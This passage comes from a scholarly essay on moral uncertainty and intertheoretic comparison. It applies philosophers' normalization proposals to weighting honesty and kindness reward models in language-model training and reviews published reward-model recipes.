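Stefan Riedener accepts the order of explanation that MacAskill rejects. On his constructivist account, comparisons result from ideal deliberation about what to do under certain epistemic norms, and do not exist independently of people who are morally uncertain. One candidate norm is conservatism, on which people should revise their beliefs no more than they need to. The account avoids positing facts about value that hold across theories, but epistemologists dispute conservatism. Riedener suggests in its defence that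 people may have a fallible ability to detect moral facts, which would make their existing moral beliefs a kind of evidence.

A developer can use Ross's method without settling this dispute. It requires considered judgments about which response is better when principles conflict, along with both models' scores for those responses. In the short story example with k = 1, suppose the developer multiplies every kindness score by m. If the developer judges the blunt truth better than the comforting falsehood, then 0.48 × 2 must exceed 0.52 × m, so m is below 1.85. If, in another case, one response is a point more honest and the other a point kinder, and the developer judges the kinder one better, then m is above 0.92. More judgments would narrow the range, unless they conflicted, in which case no single m would fit.

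These judgments fix only the product of the weight and m, which is enough to compute a weighted sum. MacAskill's objection has less force here because the developer wants weights that produce good decisions and does not need them to explain why the decisions are good. However, the judgments must come from something other than the scores, and later sections discuss data that could supply them.

### Shared rankings

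Andrew Sepielli suggested in 2009 that two theories can fix a common unit where their rankings have the same shape. If, for three options A, B and C,

[CW₁(A) − CW₁(B)] / [CW₁(B) − CW₁(C)] = [CW₂(A) − CW₂(B)] / [CW₂(B) − CW₂(C)],

then the rule treats the gap between A and B as equally large on both theories.

Toby Ord noticed that this rule contradicts itself, and MacAskill gives an example. Annie and Betty have each lived for 16 years, and a drug would give each of them 9 more. A utilitarian counts years of life, while a prioritarian, who gives extra weight to the worse off, counts the square root of each person's years. Both think that saving the second person adds the same value as saving the first, so the rule applies. Saving one person is worth 25 − 16 = 9 to the utilitarian and √25 − √16 = 1 to the prioritarian, so one prioritarian unit equals 9 utilitarian units. If they had instead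 lived for 64 years, the gains would be 73 − 64 = 9 and √73 − √64 ≈ 0.54, so one prioritarian unit would equal about 16.5 utilitarian units. Sepielli gave up the proposal in 2010 because of this objection.

The same thing would happen with reward models. Suppose an honesty model scores three responses (2, 1, 0) and a kindness model scores them (4, 2, 0). The ratios match, so the rule makes a point of kindness worth half a point of honesty. On another prompt, the honesty scores are the same but the kindness scores are (1, 0.5, 0), so the rule makes a point of kindness worth two points of honesty. Models that score thousands of responses would probably produce many such accidental matches. If the models agreed on every ranking and ratio, the rule would be safe, but the models would never conflict and the developer would not need an exchange rate.

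### Shared goods

Tarsney looks for agreement in what theories value and why, and not in the shape of their numbers. Clara is certain that pleasure is good but unsure whether beauty is good in itself. She gives probability p to a theory on which only pleasure counts and 1 − p to one on which both count. The second theory has its own exchange rate between pleasure and beauty, so she can measure beauty in units that are each worth one unit of pleasure on that theory. If a unit of pleasure is equally valuable on both theories, the expected value of an option is

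pleasure + (1 − p) · beauty.

With p = 0.6, an option that yields 10 units of pleasure beats one that yields 4 of pleasure and 12 of beauty, 10 to 8.8. The method can also connect theories that have no good in common. If Clara has some credence in a theory that values both pleasure and knowledge, the method can use that theory to link one that values only pleasure to one that values only knowledge. This works as long as all the theories that value both goods give the same exchange rate between them.

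The weak point is the assumption that pleasure keeps its value from one theory to the next. Tarsney's dissertation defends it by analogy with Bob, who is sure that utilitarianism is true but doesn't know whether a red button will save five people or kill ten. Bob assumes that a unit of pleasure is worth the same either way. If two theories give the same account of why pleasure matters, Tarsney sees no reason for its value to depend on whether beauty matters too. Rebecca Stangl suggested to him that if pleasure matters because it is part of a good life, discovering that beauty is also part of one might show that pleasure is less important than it seemed. Tarsney replies that the two theories would still be comparable, but at a different rate.

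He accepts that the assumption sometimes fails. Clara might believe the pleasure-only theory because she thinks moral facts are independent of human attitudes, and accept the other theory only if morality consists of whatever people care about. Both theories then assign value to pleasure, but for such different reasons that nothing suggests they assign it the same amount.

In other cases the content of the theories gives only a range. Simone is torn between utilitarianism and a theory that gives double weight to people below some threshold of wellbeing. The second theory might give the worse off more weight than utilitarianism does, or the better off less. If the theory includes no explanation of its weights, Simone can reasonably hold that it gives the worse off between one and two times as much weight as utilitarianism does. A range can be enough to decide. In the short story example, the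 blunt truth wins for every k between 1 and 1.8, so a range within those limits settles the choice, but a range from 1 to 2 does not.

Tarsney concedes that groups of comparable theories may be few and small. He suggests weighing theories within each group and, if the groups cannot be compared, using another rule to choose between them, such as following the most plausible group. But hard cases are no reason to refuse comparisons in easy ones, just as investors can compare expected returns even though some other values may be incomparable.

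### Do a shared base model, shared labelers or shared prompts supply the common ground?

Tarsney's condition requires both scoring functions to assign value to the same thing, for the same reason and to the same degree. Developers often build their reward models in similar ways, which might seem to meet this condition.

Suppose two reward models use the same frozen base model and compute their scores from the same features φ of a response, as w_h · φ for honesty and w_k · φ for kindness. Doubling the weights w_k doubles every kindness score without changing the features, so the shared features do not determine the size of either score.

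A shared base can also make both models reward something irrelevant, such as fluency. Suppose a more fluent wording adds 0.5 to an honesty score and 0.1 to a kindness score. A developer who treated fluency as the shared good would multiply all the kindness scores by five to equalize the two effects. In the short story example, this would raise k from 1 to 5 and make the comforting falsehood win only because the honesty model rewards fluency more than the kindness model does. Fluency fails Tarsney's condition because neither principle gives a reason to value it.

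Using the same labelers for both principles is more promising, but only if they do more than choose the better response in each pair. The scores have a common unit only if the labelers' underlying values for honesty and kindness are on one scale and the noise in their judgments is equally large for both. Using the same people guarantees neither, because their attention can differ between principles, and choosing the kinder response doesn't require them to judge how much the difference in kindness matters compared with a lie.

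*Normative Uncertainty without Unjustified Value Comparison* (Aboodi, 2022) describes how one person could rate acts under different moral assumptions in the same unit. Inti is unsure whether eating fish is permissible, because she has conflicting intuitions about animal suffering. She first assumes that animal suffering hardly matters, and rates eating the fish at 1, a morally neutral act at 0 and avoiding the fish at −1. She then assumes that animal suffering matters as much as human suffering, and rates eating the fish at −6 and avoiding it at −1. The two sets of ratings are comparable because she keeps the same unit in mind for both. Labelers could do something similar if the developer asked them to rate differences in honesty and in kindness on a single scale of importance. The developer would also have to train the models on those ratings, because a Bradley-Terry fit to the choices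 alone would discard the unit.

Shared prompts contribute least. They ensure that both models learned from the same kinds of questions, which makes it more likely that both scores are reliable for the same response. But k can still take any positive value in the short story example, where the honesty and kindness models score the same three responses. Even if the models share all three things, the strength of the regularization penalty can decide the winner when labelers are unanimous.

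A third reward model could do better. An honesty model and a kindness model resemble theories that value only pleasure and only knowledge, which Tarsney links through a theory that values both. The developer could ask labelers which response is better overall, train a third model on their answers, and then find the combination of honesty and kindness scores that best predicts its scores. Suppose the best fit is

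overall difference = 0.6 · honesty difference + 0.3 · kindness difference.

A point of kindness is then worth half a point of honesty. If longer training had doubled all the kindness scores, the fitted kindness coefficient would have been 0.15 instead of 0.3, and the combined ranking would have been the same. So this method corrects for arbitrary differences in scale, provided that the labelers' overall judgments are close to a weighted sum and trade kindness against honesty at roughly the same rate on every prompt. The coefficients already reflect how much the labelers care about each principle, so applying the weights of 0.48 and 0.52 as well would count this twice.

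### A universal scale

MacAskill argues that choiceworthiness has a single scale across all moral theories, drawing on a debate about physical quantities such as mass. Some philosophers hold that facts about mass consist in relations between objects, such as one being heavier than another. Others, called absolutists, hold that each object has a mass of its own and that the relations follow from it. Only absolutists can distinguish our world from one in which everything is twice as massive, because the relations are the same in both. MacAskill proposes absolutism about choiceworthiness. On this view, an option's choiceworthiness is a property like mass, and it can be twice as great under one theory as under another.

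His main evidence is that amplified theories seem possible. One theory is an amplified version of another if it ranks options the same way and keeps the same ratios between differences in value, but makes every difference larger. For example, Sophie believes that the welfare of her friends and family matters ten times as much as that of strangers, then comes to think that everyone's welfare matters equally. She might decide that personal relationships add no value, so that her friends matter only as much as strangers did before. Or she might decide that she has a valuable relationship with every human being, so that strangers matter as much as her friends did. The two views rank all options identically, but every difference in value is ten times larger on the second.

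MacAskill gives several reasons why it matters which of the two views is true. They give different explanations of why killing is wrong. Disappointment would be fitting if the first were true, and a new sense of connection if the second were. Sophie may also find one of them more plausible. And if she gives 80% of her credence to a non-utilitarian theory, she should act on her utilitarian view more often when it is the high-stakes version. If such pairs exist, accounts that use only the shape of a theory's scores, such as range and variance normalization, cannot be complete theories of comparison.

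The most serious objection to MacAskill's account is that it depends on a very strong metaphysical claim, that the same quantities of choiceworthiness exist however morality might turn out. He agrees that nobody should be certain of this. He puts most of his credence in the universal scale and falls back on variance normalization in case it is false.

Sepielli suggested a different universal scale, the strength of a person's disposition to blame. But someone might be slow to blame by temperament, or so depressed by a demanding theory that they would hardly react to anything. Measuring how much blame is fitting avoids these problems but raises the question of where numerical degrees of fitting blame come from. Strength is usually measured through choices between gambles, but MacAskill argues that this does not help here. A gamble on which moral theory is true makes no sense, because the objective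 chance that a theory is true can only be 0 or 1. Honesty and kindness do not face this obstacle, since both can matter at once and people can compare ordinary gambles over responses.

Multiplying a reward model's scores by six only superficially resembles amplifying a moral theory. Sophie's two views differ on what makes an act wrong, whereas two kindness models with k = 1 and k = 6 may differ only in how long they were trained. MacAskill's account would help a developer only if the scores measured the absolute importance of a difference, and not just how reliably raters notice it.

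On MacAskill's view, each amplification of a theory is a separate theory, so a question about units becomes a question about credences. A developer who doesn't know the right k could therefore spread credence over several values and take the average. Equal credence in 1 and 6 gives an average of 3.5, and the comforting falsehood wins by 1.82 to 0.96. But the average is sensitive to extreme values. With 95% credence in k = 1 and 5% in k = 100, the average is 5.95 and the falsehood wins by even more, although the developer is almost sure that k = 1, where it should lose.

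### Measuring everything in one person's unit

Jennifer Rose Carr tries to avoid comparing theories altogether. According to *The Hard Problem of Intertheoretic Comparisons*, her approach replaces credences in theories with credences about how choiceworthy an option really is, whichever theory is true. If you think an act's true value has a 30% chance of being 10 and a 70% chance of being 2, its expected value is 4.4.

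Aboodi objects that leaving out theories does not solve the problem. He imagines Extani*, who finds one value function in a blog post by Singer and another in an old manuscript by the philosopher W. D. Ross, and is unsure which to follow. Even if Extani* never thinks about theories, he has no reason to believe that the two functions share a unit. Inti can compare her ratings because she made them herself in one unit, and she could still compare them if she thought of them as theories. If she gives her two assumptions equal credence, eating the fish has an expected value of −2.5 and avoiding it has −1, so she should avoid it.

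A developer with two reward models trained on separate datasets is in the position of Extani*. Carr's approach would suit a developer who had several estimates of one quantity, such as overall quality, all in the same unit. An honesty model and a kindness model estimate different quantities, so giving one a 48% credence and the other 52% would not apply her view.

Makins (2025), in *Suppositional Desires and Rational Choice Under Moral Uncertainty*, changes what the numbers measure. Instead of asking how much value a theory assigns to an option, a person asks how much they would desire the option if the theory were true. The expected desirability of an option a is

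ED(a) = P(T₁) · d(a | T₁) + P(T₂) · d(a | T₂) + …,

where d(a | T) is the strength of that desire. Makins distinguishes two obstacles to ordinary comparisons. Theories may refer to different kinds of value, and even theories that refer to the same kind may have no common scale. Neither obstacle applies to d, because it describes the desires of one person.

Makins also argues that this prevents an improbable theory from dominating a decision merely because the stakes it assigns are enormous. In his example, a lottery winner has 0.4 credence in a theory that rates a gift to the Malaria Consortium, a charity, at 1,000 and a gift to relatives at 10, and 0.6 credence in a theory that rates them at 40 and 60. Expected choiceworthiness favours the charity by 424 to 40. But suppose the winner would desire the two gifts only to degrees 30 and 10 if the first theory were true, and to degrees 40 and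 60 if the second were. Weighting these desires by credence favours the relatives by 40 to 36.

Richard Bradley has argued that desires under different suppositions are not comparable, because a supposition is a standpoint from which a person evaluates things and not part of what they evaluate. Makins replies that people make such comparisons easily, as when someone wants to go to the beach more if it is sunny than if it rains. People also compare beliefs across suppositions, as when they ask whether rain in London given rain in Leeds is more likely than tuberculosis given a positive test. Another objection is that Makins's proposal lets people care as little about morality as they like. Makins accepts this, because his theory concerns only how to pursue one's aims, and a person who does that well may still deserve moral criticism.

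To apply this to the short story, a developer would rate how much they would want each response if only honesty mattered, and again if only kindness mattered. Suppose the ratings for A, B and C are (10, 5, 0) and (0, 0, 4). The weighted sums are 4.8 for the blunt truth, 2.4 for the vague answer and 2.08 for the comforting falsehood. These sums do not depend on k, because the ratings replace the kindness model's unit with the developer's own. To extend the ratings to new responses, the developer would multiply the honesty scores by 5 and the kindness scores by 4/k. They would need to check that the same factors hold on other prompts. They would also have to decide whose desires should count, since users, labelers and the company may want different things.

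If none of these methods is available, some conclusions still follow from the rankings alone. *The Hard Problem of Intertheoretic Comparisons* represents a theory that only ranks options by the set of all scoring functions that fit its ranking, and notes that decision rules for such theories would be extremely permissive. They would rule out little more than options that are worse than some alternative on one theory and no better than it on any other theory. In the short story example, such rules exclude the vague answer, which is less honest than the blunt truth and no kinder, but they do not settle the choice between the blunt truth and the comforting falsehood.

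## Statistical normalization in moral philosophy: arguments and counterexamples

Statistical normalization lets a developer derive an exchange rate between honesty and kindness from their scores alone, without judging how to trade one against the other. It rescales each set of scores so that the sets have the same spread by some chosen measure. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord (2020), in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, compare several measures of spread and tentatively conclude that variance is the best.

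In the short story example, the blunt truth A, the vague answer B and the comforting falsehood C have honesty scores of (2, 1, 0) and kindness scores of (0, 0, k), with weights of 0.48 and 0.52. Doubling k doubles the spread of the kindness scores, and dividing by the spread cancels the change. Every rule of this kind therefore replaces k with a number that depends on the rule but not on k. As before, A wins if that number is below about 1.85, and C wins if it is above. Longer training no longer affects the winner if it only multiplies all the kindness scores by the same factor.

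### Lockhart's principle of equity

Ted Lockhart proposed a "principle of equity among moral theories" in 2000. It assigns the best available option the same degree of rightness under every theory, and does the same for the worst. If a theory ranks all the options equally, they all count as maximally right. This is range normalization, which economists call the zero-one rule when they apply it to people's utilities.

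In the example, the honesty scores become (1, 0.5, 0) and the kindness scores (0, 0, 1), so C beats A by 0.52 to 0.48. The rule in effect sets k to 2, because it makes the full gap in kindness count as much as the full two-point gap in honesty.

Lockhart defended the principle by analogy with elections, which count every vote equally however strongly the voters feel. Sepielli (2013), in *Moral uncertainty and the principle of equity among moral theories*, objects that the principle makes the comparison of two actions depend on what else is available, compares theories inconsistently from one situation to the next, and can lead to dominated courses of action. The remaining objection is that the principle is arbitrary. As MacAskill and colleagues report, Sepielli asks why one should equalize the best and worst options and not, say, the best option and the average. Amartya Sen raised a similar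 doubt about the zero-one rule in 1970. One could just as fairly give each person's worst option a 0 and make the sum of their utilities 1, which amounts to equalizing the gap between the average and the worst option.

Adding a fourth response can reverse the ranking of A and C. Suppose the language model also produces D, a sneering and evasive reply with an honesty score of 1 and a kindness score of −k. D is no more honest than B and much less kind, so no sensible rule would select it. But including D doubles the range of the kindness scores, which halves the weight of C's advantage in kindness, and A now beats C by 0.74 to 0.52.

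### Equal say

To answer the charge of arbitrariness, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues propose choosing among the rules by a principle of equal say, which holds that theories with equal credence should have equal influence over decisions.

This is easy to violate by accident. Suppose someone equates the units of average and total utilitarianism in a world with one inhabitant. In a world of billions, far more is then at stake on the total view, so that view decides almost every question about population size, even if the person has much more credence in the average view. Equating the units in a world of 10¹⁰⁰ people has the opposite effect. Near-absolute prohibitions are another danger. A 0.0001% credence that lying is wrong unless it does as much good as saving 10¹⁰⁰ lives could override near-certainty in utilitarianism.

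Sepielli replies that theories, unlike people, cannot be treated unfairly, and that if little is at stake on some theory, the numbers should reflect that. Whether this reply succeeds depends on the purpose of normalization, and Cotton-Barratt and colleagues distinguish three. Normalization could reveal how theories really compare, provide a common scale for theories that have none, or serve as a decision rule that deliberately departs from the real comparisons so that high-stakes theories do not dominate. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues do not choose between these purposes, and disagree among themselves about whether equal say is relevant to how theories really compare.

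MacAskill and colleagues offer variance normalization as a fair rule for theories that cannot be compared, but reject it as an account of true comparisons. If there is no fact about whether more is at stake on one theory than on another, a fair rule cannot misrepresent how they compare. A developer who has two reward models and only comparison data is in much the same position. If the developer also has considered judgments about trade-offs, the rule ignores them.

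The principle of equal say counts against several of the normalization rules. Suppose one theory rates most options about equally good and a few terrible, while its mirror image rates most about equally bad and a few wonderful. The two theories should have the same influence, but equalizing the gap between the best option and the average favours the first, and Sen's alternative favours the second.

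Range normalization treats these two alike but gives wrong answers in other cases. Suppose someone has 99% credence in a form of utilitarianism whose values run from ten billion lives of agony to ten billion happy lives, and 1% in an absolutist theory that sorts acts into permitted and forbidden. A murderer is at the door, and a lie would save this person's family. Range normalization makes the lie as bad on the absolutist theory as ten billion lives of agony are on the utilitarian one, so it implies that the person should not lie. The result is the same even if the credence in the absolutist theory is only 0.000001%. Variance normalization reduces the problem. A theory that puts its options into two groups has a large variance for its range, so equalizing the variances shrinks its range relative to the other theory's.

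### Two arguments for variance

Two other measures, the average distance from the median and the average distance between two options, do about as well on these cases. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues use two formal arguments to decide among the measures.

One of the arguments measures a theory's influence by its distance from indifference. A theory that gives every option the same score never affects a decision. With three options, each set of scores is a point in three-dimensional space, and the indifferent theories form a line through (0, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 1). The nearest point on this line to a set of scores (p₁, p₂, p₃) is (m, m, m), where m is their mean, so the distance is

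√[(p₁ − m)² + (p₂ − m)² + (p₃ − m)²].

This distance is the standard deviation multiplied by √3, or by √n for n options. Since n is the same for every theory, equal distances mean equal standard deviations and variances. The honesty scores are 1.41 from the line and the kindness scores are 0.82k, so equalizing the distances sets k to √3, or about 1.73, and A wins. Dividing each score by its model's standard deviation gives totals of 1.176 for A and 1.103 for C. Subtracting the means as well gives z-scores, which some developers also use in training, but this does not change the winner.

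The argument assumes that straight-line distance is the right measure. If distance is instead the sum of the absolute differences along each axis, the same reasoning leads to equalizing average distances from the median. If distance is the largest single difference, the reasoning leads back to range normalization. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues note that straight-line distance is the only measure in this family that treats all directions alike, but concede that it is not obviously correct.

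The other argument adapts the idea of voting power, which is the chance that one vote decides an election if the other voters are equally likely to vote in any possible way. Let S be an overall scoring of the options, drawn at random from a distribution that favours no option in advance. Giving a theory T a tiny extra credence p changes the overall scoring to (1 − p) · S + p · T. If option b was ahead, this switches the decision to a only if b's lead was smaller than about p times T's gap between a and b. For small p, the chance of a switch is therefore proportional to that gap. Switches that involve three or more options are rare enough to ignore. Over all pairs of options,

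chance of changing the decision ∝ Σ |T(a) − T(b)|,

expected improvement according to T ∝ Σ (T(a) − T(b))².

The second sum has squares because it multiplies each chance by the size of the improvement, which is again the gap. Theories have an equal chance of changing the decision when the average distance between two options is the same for each theory, and an equal expected improvement when the variance is the same, because variance is proportional to the average squared distance. The squared gaps sum to 1 + 1 + 4 = 6 for honesty and 2k² for kindness, so k is again √3.

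Cotton-Barratt and colleagues find the second version more natural, since more is at stake for a theory in some decisions than in others. This version looks circular, because measuring the improvement requires a unit, which the argument is supposed to supply. They require the same normalization for measuring the improvement and for making the decision, and prove that under this requirement only variance normalization treats all theories equally.

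The proof also assumes that the chance of facing one option does not depend on which others are available. This assumption is unrealistic for a language model across prompts, because answers about short stories never appear alongside answers about tax law.

The table shows what each rule implies for the three responses.

| What the rule equalizes | Implied k | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| Best minus worst (range) | 2.00 | C |
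| Best minus average | 1.50 | A |
| Average minus worst | 3.00 | C |
| Average distance from the median | 2.00 | C |
| Average distance between two options | 2.00 | C |
| Variance | 1.73 | A |

Variance is the only measure that both arguments can support, which is a reason to prefer it. But each argument for variance depends on a choice that a reasonable person could make differently, and in this example C wins under all the alternative choices.

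### Which responses count

Adding a second copy of A, the blunt truth, to the list reverses the result of variance normalization. The honesty scores become (2, 2, 1, 0) and the kindness scores (0, 0, 0, k). Honesty's standard deviation rises from 0.816 to 0.829, while kindness's falls from 0.471k to 0.433k. The implied k is now 1.91, and C beats A by 1.201 to 1.158. Range normalization does not have this problem, because copies leave the best and worst scores unchanged.

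MacAskill and colleagues respond by adding a measure, which gives each option a weight so that the weights sum to 1. If A had a weight of one third, its two copies share that third. The weighted standard deviations return to their original values, and A wins again.

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues propose taking the weights from the decision-maker's fundamental prior, meaning the credences about options that the person would have before any evidence. If the weights came from current credences, the exchange rate would change as the person learned and acted. Gustafsson (2022), in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*, finds it implausible that what someone should do now depends on the priors they had in the past, and agrees with Pivato that the measure is an ad hoc addition. Even with these weights, the variance can still change when a new option becomes available that is exactly as good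 as an old one on every theory, because the new option brings its own weight instead of sharing the old one's.

For a language model, the policy's probabilities are an obvious measure. Two paraphrases of the blunt truth would then split the probability of giving it. But these probabilities change during training. If the policy gives A 80% of the time and B and C 10% each, the implied k is 2.13 and C wins. If it gives C 80% of the time and A and B 10% each, the implied k is 1.60 and A wins. In this example, whichever of A and C training has made more common loses to the other. A developer could avoid this by taking the weights from the frozen starting policy, which would serve as the fundamental prior.

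A measure also helps with theories that have no best or worst option. On the total view of population ethics, adding happy people always makes the world better, so there is no range to equalize. The variance can still be finite if extreme options have small enough weights. If instead the value of the options doubles each time their weight falls by a factor of four, the mean is finite but the variance is infinite. MacAskill and colleagues therefore claim only that their method covers many unbounded theories. A finite sample of reward scores always has a finite variance, although a few extreme scores can account for most of it.

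### One prompt or many

Lockhart's principle sets a new exchange rate between moral theories for each decision, which philosophers call narrow normalization. Broad normalization sets one rate for all the decisions a person might face, for example by giving each theory the same expected variance across those decisions.

Narrow normalization hides the fact that more is at stake in some decisions than in others. A question about pancakes might produce honesty scores of (0.02, 0.01, 0), which a narrow rule treats the same as (2, 1, 0). Honesty has no influence if the scores are all equal, but full influence as soon as they differ at all.

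Broad normalization preserves these differences. Suppose two prompts are equally likely and both have kindness scores of (0, 0, k), but the honesty scores are (2, 1, 0) on the first and (0.2, 0.1, 0) on the second. Narrow variance normalization picks A on both prompts. Broad variance normalization picks A on the first, where honesty varies a lot, and C on the second. If raters are equally noisy on both prompts, the developer can infer from comparison data that the honesty gaps are ten times larger on the first, but narrow normalization discards this information.

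Removing a losing option can also change which option a narrow rule picks. With B available, variance normalization picks A. Without B, any narrow statistical rule treats the gap between A and C as equally large on both principles, and C wins because kindness has the higher weight.

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues prove that narrow rules can make cyclic choices. Suppose one theory, with credence 0.4, ranks Z above Y above X. A second, with credence 0.3, ranks X above Z above Y, and a third, also with credence 0.3, ranks Y above X above Z. Given two options, a narrow rule picks the one favored by theories with more total credence. It therefore picks Y over X by 0.7 to 0.3, Z over Y by 0.7 to 0.3, and X over Z by 0.6 to 0.4.

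Cotton-Barratt and colleagues take this as a reason to prefer broad normalization. MacAskill and colleagues, who published in the same year and share two authors with that paper, tentatively prefer narrow normalization. One of their main reasons is that a person rarely knows where an option falls among all conceivable options. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues accept that broad rules are harder to use but set this aside, because they are looking for a criterion of correct choice, not a procedure for choosing. Broad rules are easier to use for a developer, who can run a reward model on thousands of responses to a representative set of prompts.

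The two works also differ on how bad circular choices are. The usual worry is the money pump, a series of trades that each look acceptable but together leave a person worse off. MacAskill and colleagues cite Arif Ahmed's argument that people with circular preferences can avoid this exploitation. Gustafsson thinks a little reasoning backwards from the final trade defeats Ahmed's solution.

### Theories with more at stake

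Broad normalization lets the stakes vary between decisions, but it does not allow more to be at stake overall on one theory than on another. MacAskill and colleagues illustrate this limitation with two forms of utilitarianism, one that counts only humans and one that counts all sentient creatures, with each animal worth half a human.

| Outcome | Humans only | All sentient creatures |
|---|---|---|
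| No humans or animals | 0 | 0 |
| 100 humans | 100 | 100 |
| 100 humans and 800 animals | 100 | 500 |

The natural view is that both theories value humans equally and the second also values animals. But range normalization divides the second theory's scores by five relative to the first's, so 100 humans are worth 100 on the first theory and 20 on the second. With variance normalization, the second figure is about 22. Under either method, someone who came to believe that animals matter would also have to believe that humans matter much less than before.

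Another of their examples is Meursault, who loses his moral beliefs one at a time. He first decides that art has no value, then that other people give him no reasons to act, and finally that even his own happiness is worthless. Less and less seems to be at stake for him. If normalization revealed true comparisons, each loss would make his remaining values more important, until he lost the last one and everything fell to zero at once.

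These examples are strong evidence against normalization as an account of true comparisons, but not against its use as a fair rule for theories that cannot be compared. When some theories already share a scale, MacAskill and colleagues therefore keep that scale and equalize the variance of the whole group with that of the other theories, rather than normalizing each theory separately. A developer with ratings of honesty and kindness on one scale of importance would likewise have a reason not to normalize the two separately, because doing so would erase the raters' comparison between them.

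### Choices that every theory ranks worse

Gustafsson presents a problem for fair rules that does not depend on true comparisons. A person has equal credence in two theories and knows that a new argument will soon raise their credence in one of them to 0.6. They will then choose between the best option on that theory, worth 5 on it and 1 on the other, and a compromise worth 4 on both.

With only two options, range and variance normalization, applied narrowly, make the gap between them equal on both theories. Both methods therefore select the option favored by the theory with credence 0.6 and reject the compromise, whichever way the new argument points.

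Before the argument arrives, there is a 60% chance that it will favour the first theory if that theory is true, so this plan's expected value on that theory is 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 1 = 3.4. The compromise is worth 4. The same calculation holds for the second theory. The person therefore follows a plan that is worse than an available alternative on every theory they take seriously, and showing this requires no comparison of value between theories. My Favorite Theory and My Favorite Option both recommend this worse plan.

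In the first version, the values at stake depend on which theory the new argument favours, which may seem odd. Gustafsson gives a second version in which a separate chance event determines them. With the same credences, the recommended plan is worth 5.3 on each theory, and always choosing the compromise is worth 6.

The problem can also arise for reward models with fixed weights and no new evidence. Suppose honesty has a weight of 0.48 and kindness 0.52, and a policy must answer two prompts.

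| Prompt | Response | Honesty | Kindness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Candid | 5 | 1 |
| 1 | Tactful | 4 | 4 |
| 1 | Rude | 4 | −4 |
| 2 | Soothing | 1 | 5 |
| 2 | Tactful | 4 | 4 |

Narrow range normalization and narrow variance normalization both pick the candid response to prompt 1, because the rude response widens the spread of kindness scores and so shrinks the normalized difference between 1 and 4. On prompt 2 they both pick the soothing response, because there are only two options and kindness has the higher weight. The chosen responses total 6 for honesty and 6 for kindness, while the two tactful responses total 8 for each.

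One reply to Gustafsson is that the person should choose a whole plan at the start and stick to it. They would then have to ignore the new moral argument when they encountered it, and it is unclear why their view at one moment should bind them later. Another reply is to normalize over every option in the decision tree, including those the person can no longer reach. With the range rule, this selects the compromise, but it makes the right choice depend on options that are no longer available.

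Broad normalization with a fixed measure avoids the problem because it uses the same exchange rate for every choice. Gustafsson acknowledges that maximizing expected value at a constant rate never leads to a plan that is worse on every theory, even if the rate is arbitrary. The remaining objections to the broad version concern unbounded theories and the source of the measure. Gustafsson thinks a universal scale of value would not remove the arbitrariness either. For example, the usual arguments for utilitarianism give no reason to believe one version of the theory over an amplified version.

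A developer could get a constant rate by computing both standard deviations once, on a fixed set of prompts and responses, and using them throughout training. The rate would still depend on which prompts and responses the set contains.

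## How published training recipes set the zero and the scale

Developers normalize reward models in ways that resemble the philosophers' proposals, usually to keep training stable. Some recipes only shift the zero point of the scores. Others also divide the scores by a measure of their spread, which sets how much a point on one reward counts relative to a point on another when a developer adds several rewards together.

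### Recipes that set only the zero

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues trained language models at OpenAI to summarize Reddit posts. They fitted a Bradley-Terry reward model to labelers' choices between summaries, then adjusted its scores so that the reference summaries, which the posters wrote themselves, averaged 0. They gave no reason where they described this step, but it makes a policy's average score easy to interpret. If the policy summarizes the same posts, its average score equals the average difference in score between its summaries and the references, and any constant C(x) that the model adds to all scores for a post x cancels.

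The score of a single summary is harder to interpret. Suppose the reference for one post scores 3 and the reference for another scores −3, so their mean is 0. A summary of the first post that scores 2 is worse than its reference, while a summary of the second that scores −2 is better than its reference. Subtracting one number from every score leaves the six-point gap between the references, which may come entirely from C(x). Removing C(x) requires a separate zero for each prompt, such as the score of that prompt's reference.

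Eisenstein and colleagues set a zero for each prompt while training the reward model. Written as a quantity to minimize, their objective for each pair is

−log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)) + η · (r(x, y⁺) + r(x, y⁻))²,

where y⁺ is the chosen response, y⁻ is the rejected one and η is a small positive number. Adding a constant to both scores changes only the second term, which is smallest when the scores are equal and opposite. A pair with a gap of 2 therefore gets scores of 1 and −1 on any prompt.

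They added the penalty so that the minimum and median of five models trained for the same task would be meaningful. Different constants also distort another rule they tried, the mean score minus the standard deviation across models, because two models with identical score gaps but different constants would appear to disagree.

The penalty works less well across principles, because the zero depends on which responses the raters compared. In the short story example with k = 2, suppose the kindness data contain only the pair A and C, which get scores of −1 and 1. If the honesty data pair B with C, B gets 0.5 and C gets −0.5, and a model that generalizes correctly gives A a score of 1.5. The lowest scores of A and C across the two principles are then −1 and −0.5, so ranking by the minimum puts the comforting falsehood C above the blunt truth A. If the honesty data pair A with B instead, A gets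 0.5 and C gets −1.5. The lowest scores are then −1 for A and −1.5 for C, so A ranks above C.

Eisenstein and colleagues note that reward models trained on labels for individual responses, such as "factual" or "not factual", need no adjustment, because the labels determine the zero. If the score is a log-odds, a score of 0 means a 50% probability. Models of the same label then share a zero, but a 50% chance of a factual error need not be as bad as a 50% chance of an unkind remark.

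Training libraries differ in their defaults for such a penalty. The documentation for TRL, Hugging Face's library for training language models, describes the penalty as a way to make scores average zero. TRL leaves it off by default, and the documentation's example sets its strength to 0.01. EasyDeL, another library, has a setting for mean-zero rewards with a default strength of 0.1. Two developers who use different libraries and accept the defaults could therefore get different zeros from the same comparisons.

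Hong and colleagues proposed penalizing the square of the average score in each training batch. They wanted to prevent over-optimization, in which a reward model keeps improving on familiar data while its performance on new prompts or responses stalls or declines. The penalty does not set a zero for each prompt. If a batch contains one pair that scores 11 and 9 and another that scores −9 and −11, it averages zero and incurs no penalty.

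They argue that the penalty restrains extreme scores because its gradient is proportional to each response's own score. But the gradient of their formula is proportional to the batch's average score, so it is the same for every response in the batch. A penalty on the square of each individual score would have the gradient they describe, and it would shrink the scale of the scores as well as set their zero.

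Their results suggest that the penalty changed more than the zero. On RM-Bench, a test of reward models, raising the penalty's strength from 0.0001 to 0.01 increased accuracy on hard pairs from 47.9% to 55.7% and reduced accuracy on easy pairs from 87.4% to 81.9%. Overall accuracy stayed at about 70%. Moving the zero cannot change which of two responses to a prompt scores higher, so the score gaps must have changed too. A developer who adds such a penalty should therefore measure the unit again.

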